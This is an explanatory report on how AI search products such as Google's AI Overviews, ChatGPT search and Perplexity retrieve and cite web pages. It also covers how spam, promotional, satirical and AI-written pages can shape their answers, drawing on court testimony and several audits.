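# AI search answers and the risk of summarising low-quality web pages

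## From a list of links to a written answer

An AI search product retrieves web pages for a question and writes one answer from them, usually with links to some of those pages. The best known are AI Overviews, the generated summaries that Google places above its ordinary search results; AI Mode, Google's separate conversational search; ChatGPT search, the web-search function of OpenAI's chatbot; and Perplexity, whose main product is answers with citations. All of them depend on what other people have published, so claims from spam, advertising or made-up pages can appear in the answer, in the same tone as facts from a hospital or a testing laboratory.

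An older search engine returns a ranked list of links, each with a title, the name of the site and a line or two of text. The reader decides which pages to open and how far to believe them. Someone shopping for an air purifier who sees a manufacturer's shop, a magazine review and a forum thread knows before opening any of them that the manufacturer has something to sell. To produce a written answer, software selects the pages and merges them into a few paragraphs. Readers can still check the links, but they see the conclusion first, and a claim from one weak page can reach people who would never have opened that page.

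Ranked lists could be manipulated too. Roytburg (2024), in *The ‘Google bombing’ 2000s trend is back*, recalled that in 2005 pranksters made a Google search for "miserable failure" bring up George W. Bush's official biography. Anyone who clicked could still see that they were on the White House website and get the joke.

### The products and their reach

Google reports the largest audience, mainly because it added the summaries to a search engine that people already used. According to company counts in EconoTimes' *Google's AI Overviews Exceed 2.5 Billion Monthly Search Users* (2026), AI Overviews had more than 2.5 billion monthly users in June 2026 and AI Mode had more than 1 billion. ChatGPT had 1.2 billion weekly users in September. These counts are hard to compare because Google's are monthly and ChatGPT's is weekly, Google has not disclosed how much its two audiences overlap, and ChatGPT's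 total includes people who use it only for other tasks, such as drafting emails, and never to search the web.

In *Q2 2026 earnings call*, Pichai (2026) told investors that Google had combined AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience. Google's help page *Find information in faster & easier ways with AI Overviews* explains that readers can expand an overview, type a follow-up question and continue in AI Mode. Readers cannot switch overviews off, but after a search they can choose a "Web" filter that shows only links. The same page warns that overviews "can and will make mistakes".

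Grossman, Smith and colleagues (2026), in *How Generative AI Disrupts Search*, ran 11,500 queries through Google on 7 and 8 December 2025. Of the 5,000 taken from a collection of real users' searches, 51.5% produced an AI overview. Complex questions from a Reddit collection produced one 94.6% of the time, while bare shopping keywords such as "star lamp projector galaxy" did so only 17.4% of the time. Queries phrased as questions were much more likely to produce an overview. A shopper who types "air purifier" may well see only links and advertisements, while one who asks which budget air purifier is best is more likely to get a written answer.

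The written answer also draws on pages beyond the links beneath it. Grossman and colleagues compared the pages behind each overview with the first page of ordinary results. On average, only about 18% of the distinct pages across the two sets appeared in both.

### One question, five stages

When a shopper asks "which budget air purifier is best?", the software searches an index of the web for candidate pages, often by splitting the question into several related searches (called query fan-out). It selects a small number of pages or passages from the results and gives their text to a language model together with the question. The model then writes an answer, perhaps naming three purifiers with a reason for each. The shopper sees the answer with its links, and either opens some of them or goes straight to a shop. A bad page can appear in the search results, be selected because it closely matches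 the question, and supply the sentence that decides the purchase. The links are only a partial record of this process, since a system can retrieve a page without citing it, and can cite a page that did little to shape the answer.

This general approach is called retrieval-augmented generation, or RAG. Software fetches documents and gives their text to a language model, which writes its answer from them. Early consumer chatbots answered mainly from their training data and were often out of date, according to Axios' *AI's brain is getting bloated with AI content*. Web search gave them current pages to work from, which was a practical reason for companies to adopt RAG. In its guide for website owners, Google describes RAG as a way to improve the quality, accuracy and freshness of answers, and says its core ranking systems do the retrieval.

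Google's guide treats "grounding" as another word for RAG, but it helps to distinguish the procedure (RAG) from the connection between the answer and the retrieved text (grounding). Grounding limits how much a model makes up, but it cannot establish that the retrieved text is true, so an answer based on a false page can be just as well grounded as one based on a true page.

### Good matches and good sources

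Source quality, meaning how reliable a page or its publisher is, needs separate attention from relevance. A manufacturer's product page matches a question about that product almost perfectly, but it is a poor place to learn about the product's faults.

HouseFresh is a small, ad-free review site that buys and tests air purifiers with its own money and earns commission when readers buy through its links (Owen, 2024). For *Beware of the Google AI salesman and its cronies*, its staff spent weeks in 2025 asking Google about purifiers and following the links in the overviews. They traced 43.1% of the cited facts to the manufacturer, with 19.4% coming from its own website and 23.7% from shop listings that repeated its data. The result covers one type of product, and HouseFresh competes with Google's summaries for readers, so it is hardly a neutral measurement of AI search as a whole. It does show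 how the problem can arise without deception, since a product listing is open about who wrote it, but someone who reads its claims in a summary has to follow the link to find out.

Other publishers work at being chosen. Search engine optimization (SEO) means shaping pages and links so that a page ranks higher in search results. Much of it is harmless, such as the clear site structure, accurate information and useful content that Google's own guide recommends. Generative engine optimization (GEO), its newer counterpart, means shaping or placing content so that AI search products cite it or repeat its claims. Grossman and colleagues call its effectiveness contested. Google advises site owners that many GEO "hacks" do nothing and that planting inauthentic mentions of a product around the web "isn't as helpful as it might seem", but it doesn't say that planting never works.

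Many of those mentions are user-generated content (UGC), which is material that ordinary account holders can post on sites such as Reddit, YouTube or Baijiahao, a publishing platform run by the Chinese search company Baidu. Somebody who has slept beside a purifier for two years can describe its noise better than a specification sheet can, but UGC is hard to judge because a paid promoter who has never owned the purifier can post a similar report.

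### What makes a page low-quality

A low-quality page may be old-fashioned search spam. Axios recounts that in the 1990s and 2000s, marketers stuffed pages with popular search terms, hid the terms from human visitors, or showed Google's crawler (the program that collects pages for its index) a different version of the page. Such pages are made to rank in search results and offer readers little.

Undisclosed promotion is harder to spot because the page can be well written. Axios reports that companies pay Reddit users to post about their products. HouseFresh found threads in which someone asked for buying advice and, hours later, edited the question to add "models Redditors recommend". Other posts listed models the author was supposedly considering, each with a link that would pay a commission on sales.

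Some websites also mass-produce text. A purifier website might publish hundreds of nearly identical pages, one for bedrooms, one for cat owners, and one for every other phrasing of the question. Google's policy on "scaled content abuse" forbids this when the main purpose is to manipulate rankings or AI answers. Generative AI has made such pages cheap to produce. The marketing firm Graphite estimates that AI now writes about half of all article-style web pages, according to Axios, though Graphite has a stake in the subject because it sells advice on visibility in AI search. Using AI doesn't by itself make a page bad, and a careful page that a person drafted with an AI tool may be more reliable than a careless one written by hand.

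Satire differs from other low-quality sources because a satirical article may be excellent satire and becomes a bad source only when software treats it as evidence. Google explained in a May 2024 blog post, *AI Overviews*, how this happened with the question "How many rocks should I eat?" Hardly anyone had asked the question before or written about it seriously, which made it a data void, a subject on which so little has been published that one page can dominate the results. In this case, the page was a satirical article that a geological software company had republished on its website, and the AI overview linked to it.

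Finally, some pages contain outright fabrications, such as noise and dust readings for a purifier that the reviewer never switched on, or an award that no one gave. Such a page may be well written and may look more thorough than an honest review that admits to testing only four machines.

These categories overlap. For example, a seller can fabricate test results, repeat them on a hundred generated pages and pay people to link to them.

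### Misreporting a good page, repeating a bad one

Suppose a laboratory review puts the yearly cost of a purifier's filters at $60, and the answer cites that review but gives the cost as $16. The answer has misreported a good source. Now suppose a seller claims on its page, with no test to support it, that the purifier removes 99.9% of viruses, and the answer repeats the claim word for word. This time the answer matches its source, but the source is bad. Both answers mislead the shopper, but a fact-checker who compares each sentence with the cited page would catch only the incorrect filter cost.

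In that comparison, a claim in an answer is supported if at least one of the answer's cited pages makes it. Misreporting a page produces unsupported claims, but faithfully repeating a bad page produces supported claims that are false, so a high score for citation accuracy does not rule them out. A model that follows its sources more closely will make fewer mistakes with good pages, but it will copy a seller's made-up claim just as closely. To keep that claim out, the system has to avoid the page or give it little weight.

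HouseFresh found both problems. The overviews repeated manufacturers' claims, and when the testers asked for reasons not to buy a purifier, many of the drawbacks given did not appear on the cited page. The overviews were positive even about purifiers that the testers had made up. Of all the pages the overviews cited, 19.5% were unrelated to the question, and most of these were cited in answers about the made-up models.

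The text of a wrong answer does not show which failure produced it. The Australian consumer group CHOICE reported in *Can you trust AI to recommend products?* that ChatGPT and Meta AI had suggested products that the group's own tests had found to be poor performers or unsafe. Someone would have to open the links to find out whether such a suggestion came from a promotional page, a misread review, or the model's training data with no web page involved.

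### Glue on pizza, May 2024

The subject became famous within days of Google bringing AI Overviews to everyone in the United States, when people began sharing strange answers on social media. Google pointed out that some of the screenshots were fake, but the best known was real. To keep cheese from sliding off a pizza, an overview suggested that the cook "mix about 1/8 cup of non-toxic glue into the sauce". Fortune (2024) and 404 Media both traced the advice to a Reddit post written 11 years earlier, apparently as a joke.

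The overview faithfully repeated a bad source, since the post did recommend glue. Many people called this a hallucination, but that word usually means something a language model makes up. Taking a joke literally is arguably a way of misreading it, but checking the answer against the post would have shown that the two agreed. Google made a similar distinction in its blog post. It attributed the glue answer to "sarcastic or troll-y content from discussion forums", and dealt separately with a small number of cases in which overviews had misinterpreted the language of a page.

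According to the same post, Google designed AI Overviews to show only information that top web results back up, and the glue advice had that backing. Google also reported that overviews broke its content policies on fewer than one in 7 million unique queries, but that figure counts harmful, obscene or otherwise forbidden material, so it leaves out answers that are wrong but break no policy.

Google announced more than a dozen technical changes, including limits on satire and on user-generated content in answers where such content could offer misleading advice. On 12 June, about a month after the launch, Roytburg's article in Fortune listed glue on pizza as a persistent recommendation.

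## How the system finds pages to read

To answer a question, an AI search product narrows billions of web pages to a few thousand words of text. Companies describe this process only in outline. Much of the detail comes from an antitrust case against Google and from SEO firms that inspect the products from outside.

### Whether to search at all

A language model can answer some questions from its training data, so search is optional in many products. Google explains in its developer documentation that its Gemini language models first assess whether a search would improve the answer and, if so, write one or more queries.

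*Characterizing Web Search in the Age of Generative AI* (Kirsten, Grosse Perdekamp and colleagues, 2025) compared how often different products search. The researchers asked each product for the capitals of 249 countries and territories. OpenAI's GPT-4o, which could choose whether to search, ran no searches and got every capital right. Gemini and Perplexity's Sonar searched every time and did no better, while AI Overviews made the only mistake, giving Atlanta as the capital of Georgia (the country). Skipping the search worked badly for news. On one day in September 2025, the researchers entered that day's trending searches, and GPT-4o wrongly reported that the boxer Ricky Hatton was alive. A needless search takes time and money, and it can also introduce errors from a bad page into an answer that the model already had right.

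Commercial questions may trigger web searches most often. *From Prompt to Recommendation* (Tannenbaum, 2026) examined 80 real chatbot prompts about law, technology, travel and beauty. ChatGPT searched the web in response to 18 of the 23 commercial prompts (78.3%) but only 2 of the 55 informational ones (3.6%). The sample is small and exploratory, and Tannenbaum works for Aiso Boost, which tracks how often AI products mention brands. If the pattern holds more widely, ChatGPT searches the web most on the subjects where sellers have the most reason to publish.

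With AI Overviews, the person has already typed a query into a search engine, so Google only has to decide whether to add a summary. Elizabeth Reid, who runs Google Search, testified that an overview appears when Google thinks it is "both high quality information and a net add to the page". Her testimony is in the September 2025 remedies opinion of the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025), which set out what Google must do after losing an antitrust case over its search monopoly. The phrasing of a query also affects whether an overview appears. When Grossman and colleagues reduced one set of questions to bare keywords, the share that produced an overview fell from 86.2% to 76.5%.

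### One question becomes several searches

People write to chatbots in full sentences, often with background that would confuse a search engine, so the software rewrites the request. According to OpenAI's help page *Searching the web with ChatGPT*, ChatGPT typically turns a question into one or more targeted queries when it uses outside search providers. Google also does some rewriting of ordinary searches. On a call with an expert witness, senior Google engineer Pandu Nayak searched for "james allan umass" with a debugging window open, which showed the system expanding "umass" to "University of Massachusetts" and allowing for the spelling "Allen". Notes from the call became an exhibit in the antitrust case, the U.S. Department of Justice's *January 31, 2025 Call with Google Engineer Pandu Nayak* (2025).

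Query fan-out goes further and produces several searches at once. In its guide for website owners, Google gives the example of someone who asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds. The model might search for "best herbicides for lawns", "remove weeds without chemicals" and "how to prevent weeds in lawn", and the results of all three go into one pool. The answer can cover more of the subject than a single search would allow, but the pool also includes pages about which herbicide to buy, although the person asked only how to fix the lawn.

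Researchers call the same step query decomposition. *Taxonomy of the Retrieval System Framework* (2026) traces it to IBM's Watson, a question-answering system that split complicated questions according to their grammar. Some newer systems learn to do it by trial and error, through training that rewards sub-queries for retrieving useful documents.

Estimates of the number of searches vary widely. In Tannenbaum's sample, the 20 prompts that led ChatGPT to search produced 42 queries, or about two each. Nick Fox, a Google senior vice president, has put the number for AI Mode at tens, hundreds or thousands per request, according to PPC Land's *AI Mode*. Outsiders can't check Fox's figure. The SEO firm RESONEO, which built a browser extension to inspect Google's AI features, reported in *What Google reads, shows and hides in its AI answers* (2026) that the sub-queries stay on Google's servers and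 never reach the browser.

Fan-out can also change the kind of question the system answers. Tannenbaum classed 39 of the 42 ChatGPT queries as commercial, and both informational prompts that triggered a search led to a commercial query. Two cases are too few to establish a pattern, but the lawn example shows how easily this can happen, since a question about weeds leads naturally to a search for weedkiller.

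### The index and the ranking

The system looks up each query in an index, a database of pages that a crawler has already visited. A page missing from the index will probably not appear in the results, however good it is.

According to the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia, Google builds its index by crawling trillions of pages, many of them spam or duplicates. It gives each page a score and tries to leave out those with no value to users. One exhibit described removing duplicates to reduce a trillion links to about 100 billion pages for possible indexing. The spam score also affects how often the crawler returns to a page.

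Google then ranks the pages matching a query by combining measurements it calls signals. Nayak put the number of raw signals at more than 100. They feed into broader scores, including one for page quality. One of the oldest signals, PageRank, uses links from other pages as evidence of a page's standing. Another, Navboost, records how often people clicked on a page for a given query over the previous 13 months. Google's early ranking resembled BM25, a standard formula that scores a page mainly by how often the query's words appear in it, with rare words counting for more.

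Google's guide describes its AI features as "rooted in our core Search ranking and quality systems" and says they also depend on the systems that block spam. To be eligible for these features, a page must be in the index and able to appear in ordinary results with a snippet. Google's *AI Overviews and AI Mode in Search* (2025) likewise says that the company has built its core web ranking systems into AI Overviews. These statements rule out a separate, unfiltered index, but they don't specify how many of the signals Google computes for each search in a fan-out.

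### Matching by meaning

Word counts work badly when a question and a good page use different words. Embedding retrieval, the usual remedy, turns each text into a vector, a list of numbers that places it in a space where texts with similar meanings should lie close together. The software scores page *d* against question *q* with the dot product:

s(q, d) = q · d

To compare two vectors, the software multiplies the first number in one by the first number in the other, does the same for each later pair, and adds up the results. It can prepare the vectors for pages in advance, so during a search it only has to encode the question and compare the vectors.

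Suppose someone asks, "Which air purifier is quietest?" A seller's page begins, "The quietest air purifier is the BreezeOne," and a laboratory's page begins, "At one metre, the unit registered 24 decibels on its lowest fan setting." Three invented numbers per vector are enough to show the arithmetic, although real vectors have hundreds, most with no simple meaning.

| Text | Air purifiers | Being quiet | Test measurements | Score |
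|---|---|---|---|---|
| The question | 0.8 | 0.6 | 0.0 | |
| Seller's page | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.1 | 0.98 |
| Laboratory's page | 0.5 | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.58 |

The seller's page scores (0.8 × 0.7) + (0.6 × 0.7) + (0.0 × 0.1) = 0.98. The laboratory's page scores (0.8 × 0.5) + (0.6 × 0.3) + (0.0 × 0.8) = 0.58. The seller's page scores higher because it answers in the words of the question. The laboratory's measurements, its main strength, add nothing to its score because the question didn't mention them. A better embedding model would connect "24 decibels" with "quiet" and narrow the gap, but the formula still wouldn't account for whether anyone had tested the machine.

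*Collapse of Dense Retrievers* (Fayyaz, Modarressi and colleagues, 2025) tested this weakness in several openly available embedding models. The researchers built pairs of short documents that differed in one respect, with 250 questions for each comparison. The models favoured documents that were short, repeated the name in the question, used its exact spelling, or put the relevant sentence first. The researchers then combined these features in a decoy document that did not contain the answer. For a question about who published the video game *Assassin's Creed Unity*, the decoy repeated the title and said the game had received mixed reviews. The competing document named the publisher, but surrounded that sentence with facts about a Nigerian town. Even the best models picked the document with the answer less than 10% of the time. Language models given the decoys then did 34% worse than with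 no documents.

Nobody writes pages quite like those, and commercial search engines use many other signals, so the 10% figure doesn't apply to Google. Google says its systems recognise synonyms and site owners needn't write in a special way for AI. Tannenbaum found only a modest effect in live products. For each of 199 prompts, Tannenbaum used a version of BM25 to score how closely the best-matching page on one organisation's website fitted the prompt's wording. The score predicted whether Gemini would cite the site somewhat better than chance (0.641, where 0.5 is chance), but barely better than chance for GPT (0.545). Tannenbaum crawled the site more than two months after collecting the answers, which could have made the result less accurate.

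### What the court learned about FastSearch

Google's own embedding model, RankEmbed, encodes queries and pages separately and compares the resulting vectors with a dot product. Google trains it on search logs and on scores from paid human raters, so the vectors may capture something about quality as well as meaning, which would be an advantage over the simple vector comparison in the purifier example.

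The court found that Google grounds its Gemini models using FastSearch, a system that relies on RankEmbed signals to produce a short ranked list. FastSearch is faster than full Search because it retrieves fewer documents, but Reid testified that its results are of lower quality than fully ranked ones. The court did not measure the difference or establish whether more spam gets through. The notes of Nayak's call are more favourable and present FastSearch as proof of RankEmbed's quality, but Google had a reason to stress this because it was arguing that rivals could copy its ranking from very little data.

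The finding covers fewer products than many people assumed. In its opinion, the court linked FastSearch to the Gemini app, Google's chatbot, and to Vertex AI, a Google Cloud service that lets other companies base their own systems' answers on Google results. In testimony excerpted by the U.S. Department of Justice, Reid confirmed that the Gemini app relies on a subset of Search's ranking through FastSearch. The court described AI Overviews separately, as summaries of Google search results, and did not say that they or AI Mode use FastSearch.

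Search Engine Journal's *Google Antitrust Case* went further, stating in its headline that AI Overviews use FastSearch and not links. The article drew on Ryan Jones, a search marketer, who speculated that FastSearch skips many spam and quality signals, and that this would explain the spammy sites in early overviews. He may be right about FastSearch, but the court's opinion doesn't support extending the claim to AI Overviews.

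The evidence that AI Mode uses FastSearch is somewhat stronger, but still circumstantial. Experiments by the SEO firm DEJAN in May 2025 suggested that it does, according to PPC Land, which noted in August 2026 that Google had not confirmed this. RESONEO's captures from July 2026 also suggest a link. In them, AI Mode appeared to share its retrieval system with Web Guide, an experimental page that groups search results by theme. Another SEO specialist had reported that Web Guide runs on FastSearch, though RESONEO cautions that this report is second-hand. AI Overviews used a different channel in the same captures. The merger of AI Overviews and AI Mode into one search experience may also have changed how either retrieves pages.

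RankEmbed is one of Google's main ranking signals, so a feature could rely on it alone and still fairly be called "rooted" in core ranking. Google's claim about its core systems therefore doesn't rule this out.

### What Microsoft, OpenAI and Perplexity disclose

Microsoft has the simplest arrangement. Its Copilot chatbot writes a query, sends it to Microsoft's own search engine, Bing, and bases its answer on the results. Michael Schechter, a Microsoft vice president, testified that such products treat search results as fact, so weak results lead directly to weak answers. In the U.S. Department of Justice's excerpts of his testimony, he gave the example of someone looking for good pizza nearby. If Bing gets few local queries because its local results are poor, Copilot may not even be able to write a good local query.

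OpenAI uses both outside search providers and its own index. *ChatGPT search for Enterprise and Edu* names Bing as the search engine that may receive queries from business and university accounts, while the general help page refers only to "search providers". Nick Turley, head of product for ChatGPT, told the court that OpenAI began building its own index because of quality problems with outside providers. OpenAI had also asked Google for a grounding partnership, but Google declined. OpenAI aimed to answer 80% of queries from its own index, but Turley testified in 2025 that it hadn't "even gotten to the 80 percent yet".

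Perplexity's Dmitry Shevelenko told the court that the company follows a similar sequence: it runs a search, identifies sources it considers high-quality, retrieves and ranks snippets from them, and has a language model combine the snippets into an answer with citations. On the blog of the search-software company Vespa, Bratseth quotes Perplexity on treating "individual sections and spans of documents" as separate units to rank. The system can therefore choose a passage because it fits the question, even if the page is mostly about something else.

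None of these accounts explains how much weight the company gives to a publisher's reliability when it ranks the results. "High-quality" in Perplexity's description could refer to a publisher's record, how well a page fits the query, or both.

### How much of a page reaches the model

Outside measurements suggest that Gemini often receives much less than the full text of the pages it finds. According to DEJAN's *Revealed*, it usually gets the query, the page's title, its address and a short snippet for each result. This differs from the common picture that Eddy Cue, an Apple executive, gave the court, in which the model takes the first ten links and reads them all.

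DEJAN's *AI Search Has a Spam Problem*, which reported on 7,060 queries and 2,275 web pages, estimated that Gemini works from about 2,000 words of page text per answer. The top search result supplied about 28% of that text (roughly 560 words) and the fifth result about 13% (roughly 260 words). DEJAN sells search optimization and inferred these amounts from outside the system, so they are best treated as rough estimates for the version of Gemini it tested.

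*Reverse-Engineering Google AI Mode* (Yesilyurt, 2025) reported that Discovery Engine, a Google Cloud service for searching document collections, limits each passage to 500 tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 375 English words. The service can attach the headings above a passage to preserve some context. Despite the title, the finding does not establish that AI Mode has the same limit.

The number of pages also varies. Across all 4,706 queries, Kirsten and colleagues found an average of 14 pages for Sonar, 9 each for Gemini and AI Overviews, and fewer than one for GPT-4o with optional search. About 2% of the queries produced overviews with more than 30 pages. These queries tended to be open-ended, such as which jobs AI agents will replace.

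Google's Web Guide gives a rare view of how many pages a system considers, analyses and shows, because it displays some of the counts. RESONEO searched for "what is a sd card" and inferred from the numbering of the results that there were 45 candidates. Google stated that it had analysed 21 of them and selected 12 for display. The generated text cited 14, including six with no visible entry on the page. Web Guide is opt-in and limited to the United States, so the proportions may well differ in AI Overviews.

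Short extracts favour pages that state a conclusion plainly and early. A careful air purifier review might open with how the tests were done and mention a rattling fan 1,500 words later. If the system extracts 260 words about noise, the model may get the decibel reading without the mention of the rattle. An extract from a seller's page leaves out no drawbacks, because the page lists none.

### Three ways in for weak pages

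Some weak pages get in through the search index, because people were writing pages to rank well in search engines long before AI answers existed. The notes of Nayak's call describe content farms, large websites that advertisers filled with useless articles to appear in search results and show ads. These sites exploited a signal that scored a page partly by how many others linked to it, and Google's engineers had to develop new signals to rank better pages above them. AI search products inherit these defences, along with any weak pages that still get past them. If a well-optimised but worthless page becomes the top result, it may supply a quarter of the text the model works from.

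Data voids let weak pages in because few other pages exist. Search companies speak of an "80–20 problem", in which building an index that answers 80% of queries is expensive but achievable, while the remaining 20% are rare, specific questions whose best sources are often obscure. Turley told the court that when sources are uncommon, OpenAI may not know they exist. A subject can therefore be a void in one company's index but not in another's, if only one of them has found the good page. Turley estimated that slightly more than half of what people want from ChatGPT depends on these rare questions.

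It isn't clear how well embedding models handle rare questions. The court found that RankEmbed particularly helped Google with them, but according to the notes of Nayak's call, it can perform poorly on them. Both could be true if RankEmbed helps as one signal among many but performs poorly when a system relies mostly on it, as FastSearch does.

Google Search was once reported to return a Holocaust denier's page as the top link for the query "did the Holocaust occur". Much good history has been written about the Holocaust, but historians rarely write pages that ask whether it happened, while deniers do. A void, or lack of reliable pages, can therefore depend on the wording of a question as well as its subject. Google later changed its ranking so that reliable pages came first.

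The court's remedies might narrow some of these gaps for other companies. It ordered Google to give qualified competitors a one-time copy of certain index data, including page addresses and spam scores. Gabriel Weinberg, the head of the search engine DuckDuckGo, testified that the scores would help its crawlers decide which sites to prioritise. The competitors would still have to crawl the pages themselves.

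Fan-out is the remaining way for a page to enter the pool, since it can turn one question with many competing pages into several with fewer. Thousands of pages compete to answer "best air purifier", including those of established magazines and testing laboratories. Far fewer compete for "quiet air purifier for a nursery under $80", which the software might also search for. A seller with a page on that subject could get in without ranking for the original question.

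Software can already help publishers look for such openings. *IF-GEO* (2026) describes a method that gives a language model a page and asks it for varied questions the page ought to answer, not simple rephrasings. The model estimates each question's popularity from 0 to 100, and the method uses the questions to plan edits to the page. A publisher could use this to make an honest page more complete, or to aim a thin one at more searches. Google's ban on scaled content abuse covers pages made mainly to exploit fan-out queries, and Google says in its guide that the tactic doesn't work in the long run.

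Tannenbaum's larger dataset, almost 35,000 answers from GPT and Gemini, suggests how much a place in the pool may affect whether a company is mentioned. When neither a company's name nor its website appeared in the visible searches and sources, GPT mentioned the company 2.8% of the time and Gemini 3.8%. When the answer cited the company's own website but no search had included its name, the rates rose to 49.0% and 58.4%. Part of that gap reflects fame, because well-known companies are easier to find and more likely to be in the training data. But a gap remained when Tannenbaum compared repeated runs of the same prompt, which kept the company's fame constant. GPT mentioned the company about 40 percentage points more often in the runs that cited its site, and Gemini 49 points.

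## Which pages AI search products cite

Outsiders can collect the links that come with an AI search product's answers, but they can't see all the pages it retrieves. Several research teams have gathered thousands of these links and checked what kinds of site they lead to, how reliable the publishers are, and whether a person wrote the text. Some of the results conflict, largely because the teams asked the products different questions and judged the sites by different measures.

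### 7,583 overviews in 40 days

*Measuring Google AI Overviews* (Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery, 2026) is the most detailed audit of AI Overviews. It covers the 55,393 searches that Google listed as trending in the United States each day from 13 March to 21 April 2026. The researchers ran each search through Google in a fresh browser with no search history. Only 7,583 (13.7%) produced an overview, partly because few trending searches are phrased as questions. Those overviews cited 61,212 pages, typically eight each.

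The researchers rated the sites with PC1, a credibility score from 0 to 1. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) built it from six sets of expert ratings of news sites in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*. The experts had used different criteria but ranked the sites in much the same order. Lin's team estimated the missing ratings, then used principal component analysis to find the weighted combination of the six sets that captures as much of their variation as possible. This combination, called the first principal component, or PC1, accounted for almost 70% of the variation. The published list covers 11,520 domains. Reuters scores 1.000, the *New York Times* 0.859 and Facebook 0.407.

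With a few exceptions, the score applies to a whole site. A Facebook post by a hospital and one by a hoaxer both get 0.407, and a careless article in a respected newspaper gets the newspaper's score.

On this measure, the overviews cited better sites than those on the first page of search results, with an average score of 0.732 against 0.611. The cited pages scored higher in all 19 subject categories, although in three the samples were too small to rule out chance.

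Xu and colleagues collected about 32 links from the first page of results for each search, but most people look mainly at the top few. The researchers therefore repeated the comparison within each search, using only the highest-ranked links.

| First-page links included | Average for pages cited in the overview | Average for first-page links |
|---|---|---|
| First link | 0.740 | 0.777 |
| First three | 0.736 | 0.753 |
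| First five | 0.734 | 0.740 |
| First ten | 0.730 | 0.696 |
| All | 0.728 | 0.618 |

The sites cited in the overview are, on average, slightly less credible than the first search result but more credible than the results at the bottom of the page. All the differences are small except the one in the last row.

Much of that difference seems to come from social media. Platforms such as Facebook, YouTube, Reddit and Quora, which the researchers counted as user-generated content, supplied 49.9% of first-page links but only 14.2% of the pages cited in overviews. When the researchers kept only the sites that also appeared on either of two other credibility lists, the gap in PC1 fell below 0.01. The first-page links remaining in those comparisons averaged about 0.8, too high to have included many Facebook posts. Google may therefore be better at keeping social media out of overviews than at choosing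 among publishers. That would fit the limits on user-generated content that it announced after the glue-on-pizza answer, although YouTube was still the site overviews cited most.

The audit also tested Google's statement that overviews are backed by top web results. On average, 29.8% of the domains cited in an overview did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Kirsten and colleagues found that 53% of an overview's source domains were missing from the top 10 results, and 27% from the top 100. Query fan-out could explain why these domains are missing.

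For trending topics at least, there is little sign that citing sites from outside the first page of search results brings in worse publishers. In Xu and colleagues' sample, cited pages from these sites had a slightly higher average score than those from first-page sites (0.757 against 0.724). Only 3.4% of them came from user-generated platforms, compared with 18.5% of the cited pages from first-page sites.

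### What the credibility scores leave out

PC1 covers mainly news sites, so many of the cited pages had no score. The researchers could rate 60.4% of the pages cited in overviews and 48.6% of the first-page links. Most of the rest belonged to social platforms or to brands and organisations, such as the National Football League's nfl.com. An air purifier manufacturer's website would probably have no score either. The calculation skips unscored pages, so an overview that cited one Reuters article and seven unscored manufacturers' pages would get a perfect 1.000.

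The choice of searches adds to the problem, since 51.4% were about sports and only 158 were about shopping. The shopping searches produced 23 overviews, which cited 232 pages, of which 112 had a PC1 score. HouseFresh found heavy reliance on manufacturers when it asked about purifiers, and this could be common across shopping questions without showing up in these averages.

The average credibility of an overview's sources can also be high when its answer comes from one unreliable page. In December 2025, Grossman and colleagues searched for "who won jake paul or anthony joshua" a few hours before the scheduled boxing match. The overview named Jake Paul as the winner. It cited several sources, but the only one that made this claim was a Facebook post from a satirical sports account. The other links would have raised the average credibility of the sources, but the answer was still wrong. Xu and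 colleagues likewise found little relationship between the quality of an overview's sources and how accurately the overview reported them.

### An audit that found the opposite

In *The Rise of AI Search*, Aral, Li and Zuo (2026) found that AI Overviews cited fewer high-credibility sites and more low-credibility ones than ordinary Google results. They ran 11,372 queries in 2024 and 2025, eventually covering 243 countries and territories, and used credibility ratings from Media Bias/Fact Check, which grades news outlets on factual reporting and political leaning.

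Xu and colleagues suggested that broad grades such as "high" and "low" hide differences that a continuous score can show. That can't be the whole explanation, because they also tried a measure based on Media Bias/Fact Check's ratings of factual reporting, and the overviews still scored higher (0.696 against 0.590).

The two teams probably compared the overviews with different sets of links. Aral and colleagues collected ordinary results through SerpApi, a commercial service that returns Google results as data. Other researchers who used SerpApi received about nine ordinary results per search, while Xu and colleagues took about 32 links from the full page. With only the first ten links in the comparison, Xu and colleagues' gap shrank to 0.034, and with only the first three it reversed. A list of about nine results leaves out many of the lower-ranked links that made ordinary search do worse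 in Xu and colleagues' audit.

Aral and colleagues also had ratings for only 18.7% of the domains cited in overviews and 20.8% of those in ordinary results, and they merged the medium and low grades into one "low credibility" group. Such a group may consist mostly of middling outlets, with few that promote conspiracy theories. For questions about what American politicians are known for, Grossman and colleagues found that 11.4% of the rated sources in overviews had a medium or low grade, compared with 10.6% in ordinary results, but only 0.5% and 0.2%, respectively, had a low grade.

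Finally, the two audits used very different queries. Aral and colleagues took most of theirs from research collections of older searches and questions, including questions posted on Quora, and many were about general knowledge. Xu and colleagues ran queries about that day's news from a single location in the United States. Google may also have improved its choice of sources between the audits. Neither team ran the other's queries, so it is unclear how much each difference contributed.

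Among sites with credibility ratings, those cited in overviews appear to be about as credible as the top ordinary results. Neither audit supports the claim that Google's summaries rely mainly on disreputable publishers. A serious problem with commercial pages remains possible, because most of them have no rating.

### Pages that AI wrote

Another way to look for low-quality pages is to test their text. In *Synthetic Sources?*, Allaham and Diakopoulos (2026) put 712 questions about health, politics and the environment to ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity through their ordinary websites. The answers cited 26,266 different pages. The researchers could extract text from 19,154 of them, which they ran through Pangram, a commercial program that estimates whether AI wrote a text. It flagged 3,056 pages, or about 16%.

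AI-text detectors make mistakes, so the researchers tested Pangram first. It correctly identified all 200 texts that people had written before ChatGPT existed and all 200 that the researchers had generated with recent models. But it missed about 31% of 105 articles from seven websites that journalists had identified as publishing AI-generated material. People may have written some of those articles, in which case the real error rate was lower.

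These tests suggest that 16% is an underestimate. If Pangram also missed 31% of the AI-generated pages among the citations, the true share would be about 23%. However, a program that wrongly flagged one human text in a hundred could still pass a test of 200 human texts without an error. In a sample where most pages have human authors, these false positives would inflate the count slightly, but not enough to change the conclusion.

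Pangram flagged as AI-generated 27.8% of the pages that Copilot cited, 14.7% of Gemini's, 9.4% of Perplexity's and 7.3% of ChatGPT's. ChatGPT had the lowest rate but cited the most pages, almost 15 per answer, so it still averaged about one flagged page per answer, compared with a little over two for Copilot.

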